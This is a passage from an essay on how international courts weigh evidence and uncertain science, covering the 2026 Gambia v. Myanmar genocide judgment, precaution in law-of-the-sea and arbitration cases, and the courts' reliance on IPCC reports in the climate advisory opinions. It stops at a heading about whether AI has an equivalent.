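Both questions arose in *The Gambia v. Myanmar*. In August 2017 an armed group, the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army, attacked police and army posts in Myanmar's northern Rakhine State. Myanmar's forces responded with what they called clearance operations. The Gambia said these were genocide, and Myanmar said they were counter-terrorism. The judgment of 19 November 2026 held Myanmar responsible on four of the five questions below, whose votes come from the guide *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*:

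| Question | Finding | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Did Myanmar commit genocide? | Yes | 9–6 |
| Did it fail to prevent genocide? | Yes | 9–6 |
| Did it fail to punish those responsible? | Yes | 11–4 |
| Did it fail to pass the laws that the Genocide Convention requires? | Yes | 14–1 |
| Did it directly and publicly incite private persons to commit genocide? | No | 14–1 |

Therefore, at least two of the six judges who were not convinced that Myanmar had committed genocide agreed that it had failed in its duty to punish.

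The Court kept its old standard of proof. Marko Milanovic, a professor of international law, writes in *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the Australian judge Hilary Charlesworth had invited her colleagues to reconsider it. He thinks the standard is in practice the same as proof beyond reasonable doubt and would also apply to accusations of war crimes and crimes against humanity. The Gambia undertook to meet that standard. Its lawyer Philippe Sands told the judges in January that the remaining question was whether they were "fully convinced", Courthouse News reported.

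In the Bosnian and Croatian cases, the Court could draw on years of criminal trials in which defence lawyers had tested the evidence. There had been no such trials over the events in Rakhine, so for most of the facts the Court turned to two UN bodies that had investigated from outside Myanmar.

One was the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar, which the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2017. Myanmar refused to let it in, so its investigators interviewed hundreds of refugees and other witnesses elsewhere and compared their accounts with satellite images. The mission reported facts that it had "reasonable grounds" to believe, a standard well below the Court's. Myanmar's lawyers argued that the mission was biased and that its conclusions lacked the proof needed for a finding of genocide, according to The Financial Express' *Rohingya survivors expect UN's highest court to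 find Myanmar committed genocide*.

The Court partly agreed about the standard. It said the mission's lower threshold called for some caution, but it found the mission's methods rigorous. As Milanovic reads the judgment, the judges considered the mission's reports even more credible, on the whole, than similar sources they had used in earlier cases. This seems sensible, because a body's threshold determines when it will announce a conclusion and is little guide to how carefully it interviewed a witness or dated a satellite image. If forty refugees who fled by different routes describe the same massacre, and images show that the village burned that week, judges may be much surer than the mission's threshold required.

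The other body was the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), which the Human Rights Council created in 2018 to prepare files for criminal trials. It had collected its evidence with the criminal standard of proof in mind, and the Court gave its reports considerable weight.

Myanmar's refusal to cooperate again raised the question of adverse inferences. The International Court of Justice treated it as a question of how much weight the evidence deserved, not who had the burden of proof. This is consistent with *Corfu Channel*, in which a state's exclusive control of the scene made indirect evidence more acceptable but did not shift the burden of proof. Shifting the burden would be hard to defend for a charge this grave, because a government could then be found guilty of genocide for keeping investigators out. But if judges ignored the obstruction altogether, governments would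 benefit from it.

### From the facts to the intent

The Court found that the forces had killed thousands of Rohingya civilians and that the evidence supported an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh, and the operations destroyed about 392 villages wholly or in part. The Court also found widespread sexual violence and attacks on children. But it held that The Gambia had not conclusively proved its allegation that Myanmar had imposed measures intended to prevent births.

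To decide whether the forces intended to destroy the group, the judges considered these facts together with the circumstances around them:

- **Background.** Myanmar had discriminated against the Rohingya in law for years, its military had spread hate speech about them, and it had conducted earlier operations against them.
- **Selection.** The forces had singled out Rohingya villages. The authorities then built on the land, including bases for the security forces, and encouraged other ethnic groups to settle there.
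- **Damage to the group's foundations.** Under this heading the Court placed sexual violence and the targeting of children.
- **System and scale.** The forces had behaved in similar ways across many places.

None of these proves an intent to destroy. A government that wanted only to expel a minority might discriminate against it and burn its villages. The Court therefore asked next whether anything other than an intent to destroy could reasonably explain the whole pattern.

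The Court rejected Myanmar's explanation that it was carrying out counter-insurgency operations. The judges accepted that the armed group had attacked the posts, but found many features of the operations "inconsistent with an intent to carry out counter-insurgency operations". For example, soldiers had systematically shot at Rohingya fleeing their villages. The Court said it was fully convinced that Myanmar's forces had intended to destroy a substantial part of the country's Rohingya population. Myanmar's government called the ruling unfair, according to AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026).

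### The six dissenters

Julia Sebutinde, Peter Tomka, Ronny Abraham, Xue Hanqin, Georg Nolte and Claus Kress wrote a joint dissent. Myanmar had chosen Kress as a judge for the case. Abraham had objected in the whaling case, too, that the majority ruled against a state on mere doubts about its aims.

The six did not doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations. But they named two other reasonable explanations for what the forces did, which were that they may have wanted to drive the Rohingya out of the country or to punish the whole population for the attacks on the posts. Both are grave crimes that do not require an intention to destroy the group.

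According to Milanovic, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the dissenters thought that even if everything the UN bodies had reported were fully proven, genocidal intent would still not be the only reasonable inference. Their disagreement was therefore not mainly about the Fact-Finding Mission, and better evidence of the same events would not have changed their votes. They would have needed a different kind of evidence, such as orders or minutes that revealed what the commanders wanted.

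An obvious reply to the dissent is that an army may kill part of a population both to destroy it and to frighten the survivors into leaving. *The Only Reasonable Inference* (Klamberg, 2026) explains that all the judges accepted this. Genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference, but the army may have other aims as well. Milanovic called the amount of confusion about this distinction "astonishing".

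In the gas example, if A proves that its hospitals used some of the 400 tonnes, it has not answered B's claim that factories used the rest. B only has to rule out the possibility that the hospitals used all of it. Similarly, The Gambia could accept that Myanmar wanted the Rohingya gone, but it had to show that expulsion or punishment alone, without any intent to destroy, could not reasonably explain the operations. Klamberg proposed that courts ask whether the evidence supports each alternative explanation and then whether that alternative excludes genocidal intent.

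The judges thus used the same logic but disagreed about the evidence. Green (2026), in *Genocide, in all the circumstances*, sided with the majority, arguing that even a policy of expulsion could not explain the killing of people in flight and the systematic replacement of Rohingya villages. He seems right about the killings, because an army that only wants people to leave has little reason to shoot them as they go. The villages are weaker evidence, because a government would also raze them and settle other people on the land to stop those it had expelled from returning.

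The casualty figures also leave it unclear whether the aim was genocide or displacement. By the Court's minimum figures, about seventy Rohingya escaped for each one killed. In the Croatian case, Serb forces spared people they could have killed, and the judges took this as a sign that the aim was displacement. But many of the Rohingya survived by reaching the border, and the Genocide Convention also covers an intent to destroy only part of a group.

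Opinio Juris had predicted in May that a finding of genocide against Myanmar would be a "genuine jurisprudential rupture". The formal rules hardly changed, but Milanovic concluded on EJIL: Talk! that the majority had assessed the evidence much more flexibly than the Court had in the earlier cases. He saw some validity in the dissenters' complaint that the majority had undermined the old test while claiming to follow it, but he considered the majority's approach legitimate on the whole.

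Mass killing often comes with mass expulsion, so if a court applying a strict test always accepts expulsion alone as a reasonable explanation, a government that leaves no written plan can hardly ever lose. A loose test makes it hard to distinguish genocide from ethnic cleansing and other crimes against humanity, as Cohen and Shany (2026) emphasised in *Gambia v. Myanmar*. They doubted that this would strengthen the protection the convention gives.

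### What an ordinary breach requires

Most disputes over technical treaties involve much less serious charges, and the Court has never fixed a standard of proof for them. In *Pulp Mills*, Christopher Greenwood wrote that Argentina should have to prove pollution only on the balance of probabilities, because a stricter standard would make it almost impossible to win an environmental case. The majority did not adopt his standard and looked for "clear evidence" linking the mill to the toxic substances in the river, without explaining how clear the evidence had to be. When the Court set Uganda's compensation in 2022, it said that responsibility must be proved to a higher standard than the amount of damage.

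A state that accused another of exceeding a treaty limit would probably have to show somewhat more than a bare probability, but would not need fully conclusive evidence. It could make its task harder by accusing the other side of too much. If B claims only that A released more gas than its hospitals could have used, B has to prove a quantity. If B adds that A's ministers conspired with the factories and forged the hospitals' records, the judges are likely to demand more certainty, and B will also have to persuade them of a motive. B may gain little from the extra charge unless it wants a remedy specifically for the deceit. In 1949, Britain failed to prove that Albania had colluded in laying mines in the Corfu Channel, but won by proving that Albania knew about them.

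Treaty drafters can reduce the problem by banning acts that inspectors can measure. In the Myanmar case the judges disagreed about what the soldiers intended, which satellite images could not show. Whether a state has exceeded a limit on tonnes of gas, or a compute threshold for training runs, does not depend on anyone's intentions. But if the treaty made an exception for a particular purpose, such as sterilisation or safety research, a court would have to judge intentions again.

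### Findings by inspectors

Many technical treaties would leave the first investigation to an inspection body, which may use a lower standard of proof than a court. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the 1993 treaty banning those weapons, has a team that identifies who carried out chemical attacks in Syria. The team names a perpetrator when it has reasonable grounds to believe that party was responsible. In 2023 it concluded on that basis that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma.

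The ruling on Myanmar suggests that the ICJ would weigh such a finding rather than discard it or simply adopt it. The judges would look at whether the inspectors were independent, how they had worked and whether other evidence agreed with theirs. If inspectors under the gas treaty reported reasonable grounds to believe that 350 tonnes went to factories, and attached meter readings, delivery records and the names of the people they interviewed, the judges could reach their own view and might end up more certain than the inspectors were. If the inspectors published only the conclusion because A insisted on commercial secrecy, the Court would have little more than an opinion that falls short of its standard of proof.

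If A had kept inspectors out of its factories, the judges could also rely more readily on indirect evidence, such as the amount of gas in the air downwind. But the general law would not require them to conclude that the factories had used the gas, and the Court's treatment of the British naval orders and the Serbian minutes suggests that it might not.

A treaty could change that by providing that the inspectors' measurements stand unless the accused state disproves them, or that a state which refuses an inspection must show that it kept within the limit. The second rule would be harsh on a government with a genuine military secret to protect, so the treaty would need to let inspectors check a site without learning everything about it. If the treaty contains neither rule, inspectors should write their reports for possible use in court, stating how sure they are of each fact and why.

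## How courts decide when the science is uncertain

Evidence about a past event, such as who laid mines in a strait, is often missing because someone hid or destroyed it, while evidence about future harm may not exist yet. For example, biologists may not know whether a depleted fish stock will recover or collapse until it is too late to save it.

The precautionary approach is the principle that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious harm. Its best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, a non-binding statement that governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. Principle 15 is fairly modest, because it covers only cost-effective measures against threats of "serious or irreversible damage", and states should act according to their capabilities.

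People invoke precaution to make three different claims. Suppose some studies link the sterilising gas in the earlier example to cancer in people living near hospitals, while other studies find no link.

- **Permission.** A may restrict the gas now, even if B has a treaty right to sell it there.
- **Duty.** A must restrict the gas now, and breaks its obligations if it waits for proof.
- **Reversed burden.** If B sues because the gas drifts across the border, A has to prove that the gas is harmless, instead of B proving that it is harmful.

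Reversing the burden of proof is the most demanding of these claims, because a court that could not tell whether the gas was dangerous would have to rule against A.

### Southern bluefin tuna

Southern bluefin tuna sells mainly in Japan, for sashimi. Under a 1993 treaty, Australia, Japan and New Zealand set catch limits that could change only if all three agreed. Japan wanted a higher limit but didn't get it. In 1998 it began catching more than its share in what it called experimental fishing, and it planned three more annual programmes from 1999.

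Japan said it needed these catches to estimate more reliably how well the stock could recover, and that they posed no further threat. Australia and New Zealand said the catches could endanger the stock. All three governments agreed that the stock was at its lowest level in history. In July 1999, Australia and New Zealand began an arbitration under the law of the sea convention. They also asked ITLOS for provisional measures until the arbitrators could take over.

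Japan argued that the dispute was scientific rather than legal, and that any disagreement left after six months of talks should go to a panel of independent scientists. The judges replied that the states also disagreed about the law, since the convention obliges them to cooperate in conserving the species. The only expert the judges heard was the fisheries scientist John Beddington. Australia and New Zealand called him, and Japan's advocate cross-examined him.

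ITLOS issued its interim order in the *Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases* (1999) four weeks after the request. The judges wrote that they could not "conclusively assess the scientific evidence", but that the states should act with "prudence and caution" to prevent serious harm to the stock. They voted 18 to 4 to hold each state to its last agreed annual limit, which was 6,065 tonnes for Japan, 5,265 for Australia and 420 for New Zealand. They also voted 20 to 2 to bar each state from experimental fishing unless the other two agreed to it or the catch counted towards its limit.

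The judges used the parties' own limits rather than choosing a safe catch themselves. Because research catches counted towards those limits, they also did not have to decide whether Japan's fishing was genuine research, the question that took up most of the whaling judgment fifteen years later.

Australia and New Zealand had asked the tribunal to tell all three states to follow the precautionary principle. The judges did not mention the principle in their order, although their reasoning was similar to it. Tullio Treves, one of the judges, wrote in a separate opinion that precaution is inherent in the notion of provisional measures. This seems right. Provisional measures always guard against harm that nobody has yet established, so the tuna order does not show that a state breaks the law whenever it fails to take precautions.

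In August 2000 the arbitrators held by four votes to one that they lacked jurisdiction, so they did not rule on the merits, and they revoked the interim limits. The 1993 treaty allowed disputes to go to a court or to arbitration only with the consent of every party. The majority read this as excluding the compulsory procedures of the law of the sea convention. Kenneth Keith, who later sat in the whaling and pulp mill cases, dissented. Röben (2002), in *The Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases*, found the award unconvincing.

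Any ruling on the science in 2000 might have been based on bad data. In 2006, the three countries' tuna commission cut Japan's catch limit to 3,000 tonnes after reviews found evidence that large catches had gone unreported for years.

### Cooperation instead of a ruling on harm

In 2001, Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) to suspend the United Kingdom's authorisation of a plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea, until arbitrators could hear the case. The plant was to turn material from spent nuclear fuel into a new fuel called mixed oxide, or MOX, and Ireland feared radioactive pollution and accidents during shipments. Ireland argued explicitly that precaution reversed the burden of proof, so the United Kingdom had to show that the plant would do no harm. The United Kingdom answered that Ireland had produced no proof of serious harm.

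The judges refused the suspension without ruling on who had to prove what. ITLOS's *Order in the MOX Plant Case* (2001) explains that they saw no urgency, because the arbitral tribunal was due to form in about two months and the United Kingdom had assured them that the plant would cause no extra shipments by sea until the summer of 2002. But they held that "prudence and caution" required the two governments to exchange information about the plant's risks, monitor them and work out measures against pollution.

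Judge Rüdiger Wolfrum gave a good reason in a separate opinion for not reversing the burden of proof at this stage. If an applicant had only to describe a plausible risk, courts would grant interim orders almost automatically, although these orders are supposed to protect the rights of both sides.

The arbitrators suspended the MOX case in 2003 because it might belong before the European Union's court. That court held in 2006 that Ireland had broken EU law by suing elsewhere. Ireland then withdrew the case, so no tribunal decided whether the MOX plant harmed the Irish Sea.

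In *Land Reclamation* (2003), the same duty to cooperate led to a much more definite result. Singapore was extending its coast into the narrow straits between it and Malaysia, and Malaysia claimed that the works threatened serious and irreversible damage to the sea. ITLOS let the works continue but unanimously ordered the two governments to set up a group of independent experts, who had a year to determine the effects and propose remedies. Until then, Singapore was not to build in ways that might seriously harm the marine environment.

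The two governments each appointed two professors of coastal engineering and jointly hired a consultancy to assist them. Yeo (2005), in *Remarks In Parliament By Singapore Foreign Minister George Yeo*, reported that the professors unanimously found no major impact among the 57 they identified. Forty were slight, meaning a mathematical model could detect them but measurements in the water probably could not. The other 17 ranged from minor to moderate, and the professors made seven recommendations for reducing the harm.

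Both governments accepted the recommendations and signed a settlement in April 2005. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's final award, *Land Reclamation by Singapore in and around the Straits of Johor* (2005), includes the settlement's text as an annex. Singapore agreed to reshape one shoreline and to keep part of the seabed there dredged to 12 metres. It also paid 300,000 Singapore dollars to protect a Malaysian jetty from erosion, and 374,400 ringgit to fishermen, enough for 72 people at 5,200 ringgit each.

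Conditions were unusually good for a joint study. According to the Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *MFA Spokesman's Comments on Judgement by the International Tribunal*, Singapore had agreed to one before the order. Engineers can model currents and sediment reasonably well. The main change was to a stretch of coast that Singapore had not finished designing, and Yeo said the payments were very small compared with the cost of continuing the arbitration. Ireland, by contrast, wanted to stop the MOX plant from opening, which left less room for a technical compromise.

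A joint study also carries a risk for the applicant, because the project usually continues while the experts work. The order to avoid serious harm came before the experts' findings, so it could not be precise. If the experts had found severe damage after a year of building, their report might have come too late to prevent it.

### Precaution as part of due diligence

The strongest judicial statement of the duty to take precautions is in an advisory opinion on seabed mining by ITLOS's Seabed Disputes Chamber, *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011). The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, where a company needs a state to sponsor it. In 2010 the Authority asked the chamber for an opinion on what a sponsoring state must do.

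A sponsoring state's main obligation is due diligence. It must make serious efforts to prevent damage, by passing suitable laws and enforcing them, but it does not have to guarantee that none will occur. The effort required depends on the risk and on current knowledge, so a state owes more care when minerals are being extracted than when they are being explored for.

The chamber brought precaution into this obligation in three steps:

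1. The Authority's regulations on exploring for two types of mineral deposit already told sponsoring states to apply Principle 15. The regulations thus made a non-binding statement binding.
2. Precaution is in any case part of due diligence, even where the regulations do not apply. If the evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks", a state that disregards them has failed in its duty.
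3. So many treaties now include precaution that there is a trend towards making it customary international law, which binds states without a treaty.

Commentary published by the American Society of International Law called the last point perhaps the most significant. But the chamber had identified only a trend towards a rule, and the support for it was thin. The chamber cited *Pulp Mills*, where the ICJ had said that precaution "may be relevant" to interpreting the treaty on the River Uruguay. It did not quote the rest of that sentence, in which the ICJ added that this did not reverse the burden of proof.

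The link to due diligence is more persuasive because it follows from what diligence means. Suppose early studies suggest that clouds of sediment from a mining machine could smother animals many kilometres away. A careful government would take the studies into account even though they were preliminary, and might order monitoring, limit the machine's use or postpone the permit. ITLOS made the same link for greenhouse gases in its 2024 climate opinion.

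### Reefs in the South China Sea

Sometimes judges are uncertain because one side stays away. In 2013 the Philippines began an arbitration against China over the South China Sea, and China refused to take part. The Philippines claimed, among other things, that China had destroyed coral by building artificial islands on seven reefs. The arbitrators could not accept this without checking it, because the law of the sea convention, like the ICJ's Statute, requires them to be satisfied that a claim is well founded in fact and law even when the respondent is absent.

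The Philippines had submitted reports by a marine biologist, Kent Carpenter. The tribunal appointed three coral reef specialists, Sebastian Ferse, Peter Mumby and Selina Ward, to give an independent opinion. They also considered publications by Chinese officials and scientists defending the construction. China's State Oceanic Administration had described the effects on the reefs as temporary and recoverable, but the specialists disagreed. They sent their report to both governments for comment, and China did not reply.

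In its award of July 2016, the tribunal said it had "no doubt" that the construction had caused devastating and long-lasting damage. The damage had already happened, and satellites had photographed the islands as they grew, so the finding was not precautionary. The tribunal was more cautious about the Philippines' complaint that Chinese fishermen used cyanide and explosives, and did not find a breach because there was little recent evidence.

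The tribunal's handling of a missing document is also useful for other technical disputes. Chinese officials had said several times that China had assessed the environmental impact of the works. The tribunal asked for a copy of the assessment and got none. It said it could not determine whether China had made a proper assessment, but it could still find a breach because the convention also requires a state to communicate the results, and China had not done so.

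### Sandeels and the best available science

In these cases a state wanted another to be more careful, but the European Union brought a case against the United Kingdom because it thought the British had been too careful. Sandeels are small fish eaten by puffins and other seabirds, and caught mostly by Danish boats for fishmeal and oil. In March 2024 the United Kingdom banned sandeel fishing in the English part of the North Sea, and Scotland banned it in Scottish waters. The post-Brexit trade agreement gave EU boats access to those waters but let each side adopt conservation measures based on the "best available scientific advice".

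The EU requested arbitration in October 2024, and three arbitrators decided the case in the following April, in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Ruling* (2025). The EU argued that the advice behind the English ban relied on a flawed computer model of who eats whom in the North Sea. The arbitrators examined three criticisms of the model:

- It misrepresented how many sandeels die from fishing.
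- It grouped together sandeels of different ages and sizes, and also different kinds of seabird.
- It did not properly reflect where the predators feed.

The United Kingdom defended the model and argued that precaution justified the bans in any case. *Sandeels and Sovereignty* (Procter, 2025) reports that the tribunal sided with the United Kingdom on the science, finding that it had based its decision on the best scientific advice. Science could therefore count as "best available" even if it was open to reasonable criticism. This standard resembles the World Trade Organization's test of respectable science.

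The agreement also required each side to have regard to the principle of applying proportionate measures. For each ban, the arbitrators compared benefits with costs and considered whether a less restrictive measure was available. Scotland's ban met this requirement. For English waters, they held that the United Kingdom had not properly weighed the economic and social cost to EU fleets, which had a right of access until mid-2026. The legal publisher LexisNexis's *EU–UK TCA arbitration upholds North Sea sandeel ban* (2025) describes this as a procedural breach for England to correct. Both sides claimed to have won, and the United Kingdom did not have to reopen the fishery immediately.

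### Which claims courts accept, and who makes policy

Courts have accepted that governments may take precautions when the science is uncertain, within the limits of each treaty. In the *Hormones* beef case, the WTO's Appellate Body held that precaution did not excuse Europe from the required risk assessment. In the sandeel case, the tribunal held that a government must weigh the costs of a measure even when sound science supports it.

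International courts have accepted a limited duty of precaution. A state that already has to protect the sea or prevent damage cannot ignore a credible warning just because it is unproven. Courts have not settled whether this duty exists apart from any treaty.

No court in these cases accepted the reversed burden of proof as a general rule, and the ICJ expressly rejected it in *Pulp Mills*. But states can write it into a treaty. For example, the 1996 protocol on dumping waste at sea bans all dumping except for listed materials, and even those need a permit based on an assessment. Duties to assess risks and share the results have part of the same effect, because they make the state that creates a risk investigate it.

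A common objection to precaution is that it lets judges make policy. Scientists may show that a catch of 8,000 tonnes carries a one-in-ten risk of collapse, but scientific evidence cannot settle whether that risk is worth taking. Restricting an activity often carries risks too. Japan could argue that without experimental fishing everyone would go on managing the tuna in ignorance, and restricting the sterilising gas might cause infections in hospitals. A judge who tells the parties to be careful therefore has to decide which danger matters more, and judges do not answer to voters for such decisions in the way that governments do.

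Tribunals' past decisions make the objection less convincing. In the tuna case, the tribunal used catch limits the states had agreed to, and in the Singapore case, it left the remedy to experts and negotiators. The sandeel arbitrators came closer to making policy when they weighed protecting seabirds against fishing income. But they were applying a proportionality rule that both sides had agreed to, and they mainly criticized how the government had reached its decision.

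The 2011 opinion is more vulnerable because it obliges a state to respond to plausible risks but does not specify how strong the response must be. If A ignored every study linking the gas to cancer, a court could find a breach without making policy. But if A had cut releases by 10% and paid for more research, the judges would have to decide whether 10% was enough, and they could not determine that from the cancer studies or Principle 15.

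## Why courts accepted the climate panel's reports as settled science

In the tuna and sandeel disputes, tribunals had to work around disagreements among scientists. Judges had an easier task in two advisory opinions on climate change, because governments accepted the same account of the science. ITLOS delivered its opinion on 21 May 2024 and the ICJ on 23 July 2025. Both took most of their scientific facts from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments set up in 1988 to assess climate research.

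### How the panel writes an assessment

The IPCC has 195 member countries and does no research of its own. Every five to seven years, its authors review thousands of published papers. One working group covers the physical science, another the effects of climate change and how people can adapt, and a third ways to reduce emissions.

Governments agree on the outline of each report, and scientists then write it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Inside the IPCC 61st Plenary Meeting* describes delegates spending several days on the outline of a report on cities, but notes that governments don't develop the content. Outside experts and governments comment on the drafts. Government delegates then approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line, by consensus, while the scientists check that each sentence still matches the underlying chapters. This process is slow and can produce cautious wording,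 but it helps courts because a government can hardly dismiss a sentence its own delegates approved.

The authors state some findings as plain facts. They give others a level of confidence, from very low to very high, which depends on how good the evidence is and how far it agrees. Where they can estimate a probability, they use words with fixed meanings. The ICJ's opinion repeats findings that use three of them:

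| IPCC term | Probability | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | At least 90% | Human influence was the main driver of sea level rise since 1971 |
| Likely | At least 66% | Human influence has increased the chance of extreme events such as heatwaves and droughts |
| More likely than not | Over 50% | Warming will reach 1.5°C before 2040 even if emissions are very low |

These terms do not correspond to legal standards of proof. A "likely" finding would be enough where a claimant only had to show that something was more probable than not, but far too weak where the ICJ demands fully conclusive evidence. Neither court had to say how the terms relate to those standards, because neither was deciding a claim against a particular state.

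### The law of the sea opinion

In December 2022, a group of small island states asked ITLOS what the law of the sea convention requires states to do about climate change. The convention does not mention greenhouse gases, but it defines marine pollution as the introduction by humans, directly or indirectly, of substances or energy into the sea with harmful effects. Carbon dioxide is a substance, and it makes seawater more acidic when it dissolves. The heat that greenhouse gases trap is energy, and much of it ends up in the ocean. Based on this definition and the IPCC's findings on the damage to marine life, the judges held that greenhouse gas emissions are marine pollution, so the convention's existing duties applied to them.

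*The ITLOS Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and International Law* (Rioseco, 2025) notes that no participant challenged the authority of the IPCC's reports. The judges nevertheless described in detail how the panel works, including its confidence levels and the role of governments. *Why Climate Science Matters for International Law* (Torre-Schaub, Verfassungsblog, 2024) says the judges relied on findings of very high confidence to conclude that scientists broadly agree warming above 1.5°C would have severe consequences for the sea.

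The convention requires states to take "all necessary measures" against marine pollution. ITLOS's *Tribunal Delivers Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 31* (2024) says that states must determine these measures objectively, taking into account the best available science, the 1.5°C goal and the timeline for reaching it. States have a duty of due diligence, and the standard is "stringent" because of the high risk of serious and irreversible harm. What a state must do still varies with its means.

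### The ICJ's opinion

The ICJ said that it would rely primarily on the IPCC's reports, which the participants agreed were the "best available science". The text of the opinion, in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), adopts many of the panel's findings, including these:

- Human activities have "unequivocally" caused global warming. The average surface temperature in 2011–2020 was 1.1°C higher than in 1850–1900.
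- The concentrations of the three main greenhouse gases are higher than at any time in at least 800,000 years.
- Between 3.3 and 3.6 billion people are highly vulnerable to climate change.
- Developed countries produced 57% of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019, and the least developed countries 0.4%.

None of these findings is a legal rule, so the Court had to combine them with existing law. For example, the duty of due diligence already required more care as harm became more probable or more serious, as the 2011 seabed opinion had also held. The IPCC had found, with very high confidence, that the risks and losses grow with every increment of warming. The Court therefore concluded that states must meet a stringent standard when they take measures to reduce emissions. It applied the same standard to the climate plans that each party to the 2015 Paris Agreement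 must submit, which limits governments' freedom over what to put in them.

Science had a smaller role in the Court's treatment of the 1.5°C goal. The Paris Agreement aims to keep warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The Court held that 1.5°C is now the parties' primary goal. Katalin Sulyok's *On the Science-Coloured Glasses of the ICJ* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025) lists this among the conclusions founded on climate science. But the Court relied mainly on the parties' own decisions in 2021 and 2023 to pursue the lower figure. It added that this reading was consistent with the agreement's reference to the best available science. Relying on the parties' decisions was safer for a court, since scientists can estimate the damage at 1.5°C and at 2°C but cannot decide for governments how much damage to accept.

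The Court also did not examine the possible pathways to 1.5°C, as Foster notes in *Science and the Precautionary Principle*. Some allow the temperature to exceed the goal for a time, and some depend on removing carbon dioxide from the air later. The choice of pathway affects how quickly emissions must fall now. The Court said that all the national plans together must be capable of achieving the goal, but it did not work out any country's share.

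Rioseco's main objection to the ITLOS opinion is that a government does not consent to a legal obligation by endorsing a scientific report. He thought the tribunal should have explained more fully how it got from the science to a stringent standard. The objection is not strong, because the judges were mostly applying existing duties rather than creating one out of the reports. Those duties already depended on facts, such as what is "necessary" to control pollution, and a court cannot apply them without finding out what the pollution does. But Rioseco is right that ITLOS gave governments trying to comply little guidance on how to weigh science against the other factors it listed, such as their resources.

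### The private meeting

On 26 November 2024, six days before the hearings opened, judges of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) met a group of past and present IPCC authors. The panel's chair, Jim Skea, led the group, according to the IPCC. According to *The Court meets with scientists of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (ICJ, 2024), the meeting was meant to improve the judges' understanding of the panel's key findings. The Court did not publish the questions or the answers.

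Verfassungsblog's *The Return of Not-Quite "Phantom Experts"?* (2024) asked why the judges had met the scientists in private instead of hearing them at the public hearings. The closed meeting lacked the usual safeguard of questioning by the parties, and the article found the Court's legal basis for it unclear.

The Court was more open here than with the unnamed experts it had used in earlier cases. It announced the meeting and mentioned it in the opinion, and anyone could read the reports the scientists had come to explain. Yet the governments that spoke the following week did not know what had been said at the meeting that they might need to answer. If a judge had asked how reliably scientists can trace a flood to emissions, and a scientist had answered more confidently than most colleagues would, the several governments arguing that such links are impossible to prove would have wanted to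 reply.

The meeting probably did little harm, because the participants accepted the reports and the opinion cites published findings. Sulyok thinks it may well have helped by making the judges confident enough to give science such a central place. But the Court could have had the same benefit from a public session, or published a transcript. A private meeting would be much harder to defend in a contentious case, where a scientist's answer might decide whether one state has to pay another.

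### Why the judges could rely on the reports so easily

Participants in the ICJ proceedings included Saudi Arabia and the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries, as well as island states that may disappear under the sea. They disagreed strongly, but mainly about the law. In the ITLOS proceedings, for instance, some argued that complying with the Paris Agreement automatically fulfilled a state's duties under the law of the sea. Since nobody offered a rival account of the climate, the judges did not have to choose between experts.

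That agreement may not last, because the United States announced in January 2026 that it would withdraw from the IPCC. A court could no longer assume that every major government endorses the next report, although the withdrawal does not make the existing findings less reliable.

It also helped that these were advisory proceedings. The ICJ said it would not determine whether any particular state had broken the law. A government could therefore accept that emissions cause harm without conceding that it owed anyone money.

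The facts needed for the climate opinions were also general. They concerned the whole planet and had been examined in thousands of studies. The IPCC's method works best for such questions because it relies on comparing many independent results. In *Pulp Mills*, where the Court had been much more reluctant to engage with the science, the judges needed to know what one factory had done to one stretch of river, a question that far fewer studies address.

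### Tying one state to one harm

The reports would settle much less if an island state sued a large emitter over damage from a particular flood. The ICJ held that emitting greenhouse gases is not unlawful in itself, so the island would first have to prove that the emitter had failed in a legal duty, for example by not regulating its companies' emissions with due diligence. To obtain compensation, it would also have to show a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between that failure and its loss.

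The Court divided the question of causation in two. A court must ask whether climate change caused the event, and then how far the resulting damage is due to a particular state. Science can often answer the first part. Researchers run climate models with and without human emissions and compare how often such a flood occurs. If its probability in any year is 1% without the emissions and 3% with them, emissions have tripled the risk. Researchers often express this as the share of the risk that is due to emissions:

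1 − (1% ÷ 3%) = about 67%

Now suppose that the flood cost $1 billion and that the defendant produced 2% of all human emissions. Suppose also that a quarter of its emissions resulted from unlawful failures to regulate. One way to calculate its share of the loss would be:

$1 billion × 67% × 2% × 25% = about $3.3 million

No international court has adopted this formula, and a defendant could challenge almost every step. Even if the risk tripled, this flood might have happened anyway. The formula also assumes that damage rises in proportion to emissions, but a sea wall may hold until the water reaches a certain height and then fail completely. The 25% is the hardest figure to establish because it depends on what the state would have emitted if it had obeyed the law.

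The ICJ said that judges could assess causation case by case, although the link was more tenuous for climate change than for local pollution. It rejected both the argument by some participants that causation was impossible to prove for climate change and the argument by others that courts should presume it. It also said that a state must prove causation to get compensation, but not to establish that another state broke the law. The island could therefore win a declaration that the defendant had failed in its duty, and an order to stop, without proving that the failure caused the flood.

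Judges can disagree about responsibility even when the data are undisputed. Sulyok describes two judges who relied on different sets of IPCC data, which she considers equally robust. Abdulqawi Yusuf stressed the rich countries' large share of emissions since 1850 and wanted responsibility to reflect it. Georg Nolte stressed that 42% of the total dated from after 1990, when emerging economies became major emitters, and that only a limited part of all emissions resulted from wrongful acts. Both used the data correctly but disagreed about which emissions should count, a question that another climate assessment could not settle.

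### Whether AI has an equivalent

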